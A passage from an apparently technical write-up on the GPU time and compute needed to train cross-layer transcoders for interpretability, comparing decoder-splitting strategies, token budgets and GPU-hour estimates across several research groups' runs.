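| Decoder split by output, dense | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
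| Decoder split by output, sparse with temporary copies | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s |
| Decoder split by output, fused sparse kernel | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

The fastest version is 2.9 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the improvement comes from the new split, which makes the step 1.9 times as fast even with a dense decoder. Skipping the zeros speeds it up by a further factor of 1.6.

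Splitting by output reduced the time for computation and memory access by 44%, even though the dense decoder does the same number of operations under both splits. In the baseline, every GPU repeatedly reads and writes full-length reconstructions for all 36 layers, whereas with the new split it handles only a short slice of each one. Memory traffic must therefore have taken up much of the baseline's time, which helps explain why cutting the arithmetic 56-fold didn't save more.

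The search for the largest latents may account for much of the remaining communication. If one copy of the dictionary spans all 128 GPUs, step 2 collects 128 × 360 = 46,080 scores per token, nearly a third as many numbers as a complete reconstruction. OpenAI's limit on candidates would reduce this number. With at most six candidates per GPU, step 2 would collect 768 scores per token and miss about 1% of the active latents if they fall on GPUs at random.

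EleutherAI saw a smaller benefit than Zhuo and colleagues from splitting the decoder by output. On four NVIDIA A40 GPUs in one machine, with 524,288 latents and 64 active, its implementation reached 47.8% of the GPUs' theoretical speed, versus 40% when split by latent, which makes each step about 1.2 times as fast. The benefit may be smaller because, with only four GPUs, each slice of the output is still a quarter of the full length.

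### What training runs cost

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used dense products throughout. Their largest runs took about 3 billion tokens for the research model and 16 billion for Haiku. They don't report the compute for either run, but they do estimate what CLTs for two of Google's open models would need:

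| Dictionary | Latents in all layers | Tokens | Tokens per latent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, research model | 10 million | 3 billion | 300 | not given |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | 530 | not given |
| Their estimate for Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 500 | 210 (H100) |
| Their estimate for Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 600 | 3,844 (H100) |
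| Draye and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 0.3 billion | 290 | 136 (H100) |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.18 million | 3.2 billion | 2,700 | about 4,900, from step time |

The estimates for Gemma come to 3.8 × 10²⁰ and 6.9 × 10²¹ operations. Counting six operations per parameter per token gives totals within about 5% of these. The Haiku run must have been much larger. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 30 million latents would have 2.4 trillion parameters, and training it on 16 billion tokens would take 32 times as much compute as the 9B estimate, or about 123,000 H100-hours. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so the true figure could be very different.

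The Gemma estimates also assume that the GPUs run at 50% of their peak speed, and the open projects did not come close to that. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT on eight H100s in 17 hours. At 50% of peak, the run would have taken only about 2.5 hours even if all the arithmetic had been dense. The actual run did less arithmetic than that, because their library switched from dense decoding to a sparse kernel once few enough latents were active (about 100 for a dictionary of this width).

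The baseline of Zhuo and colleagues was similarly slow. At 1.025 seconds per batch, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 14,200 GPU-hours, roughly seven times as many as H100s would need at half their peak speed. The fastest version reduces this to about 4,900 GPU-hours, or 39 hours on 128 GPUs. A team that estimates the GPU time for a CLT from an operation count alone could therefore run out long before training ends.

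Anthropic trained its CLTs on far fewer tokens per latent than the roughly 2,400 OpenAI used for its largest SAE. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly less than proportionally with the number of latents, and describe this as a best guess based on earlier experiments, not a precise scaling law. Each token supplies data from every layer, but this doesn't give an individual latent more examples, because each latent reads from only one layer.

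Anthropic has published no newer training compute figures for its CLTs. Its *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 still uses CLT latents and reports steering experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5, but gives neither the dictionary's size nor its training compute.
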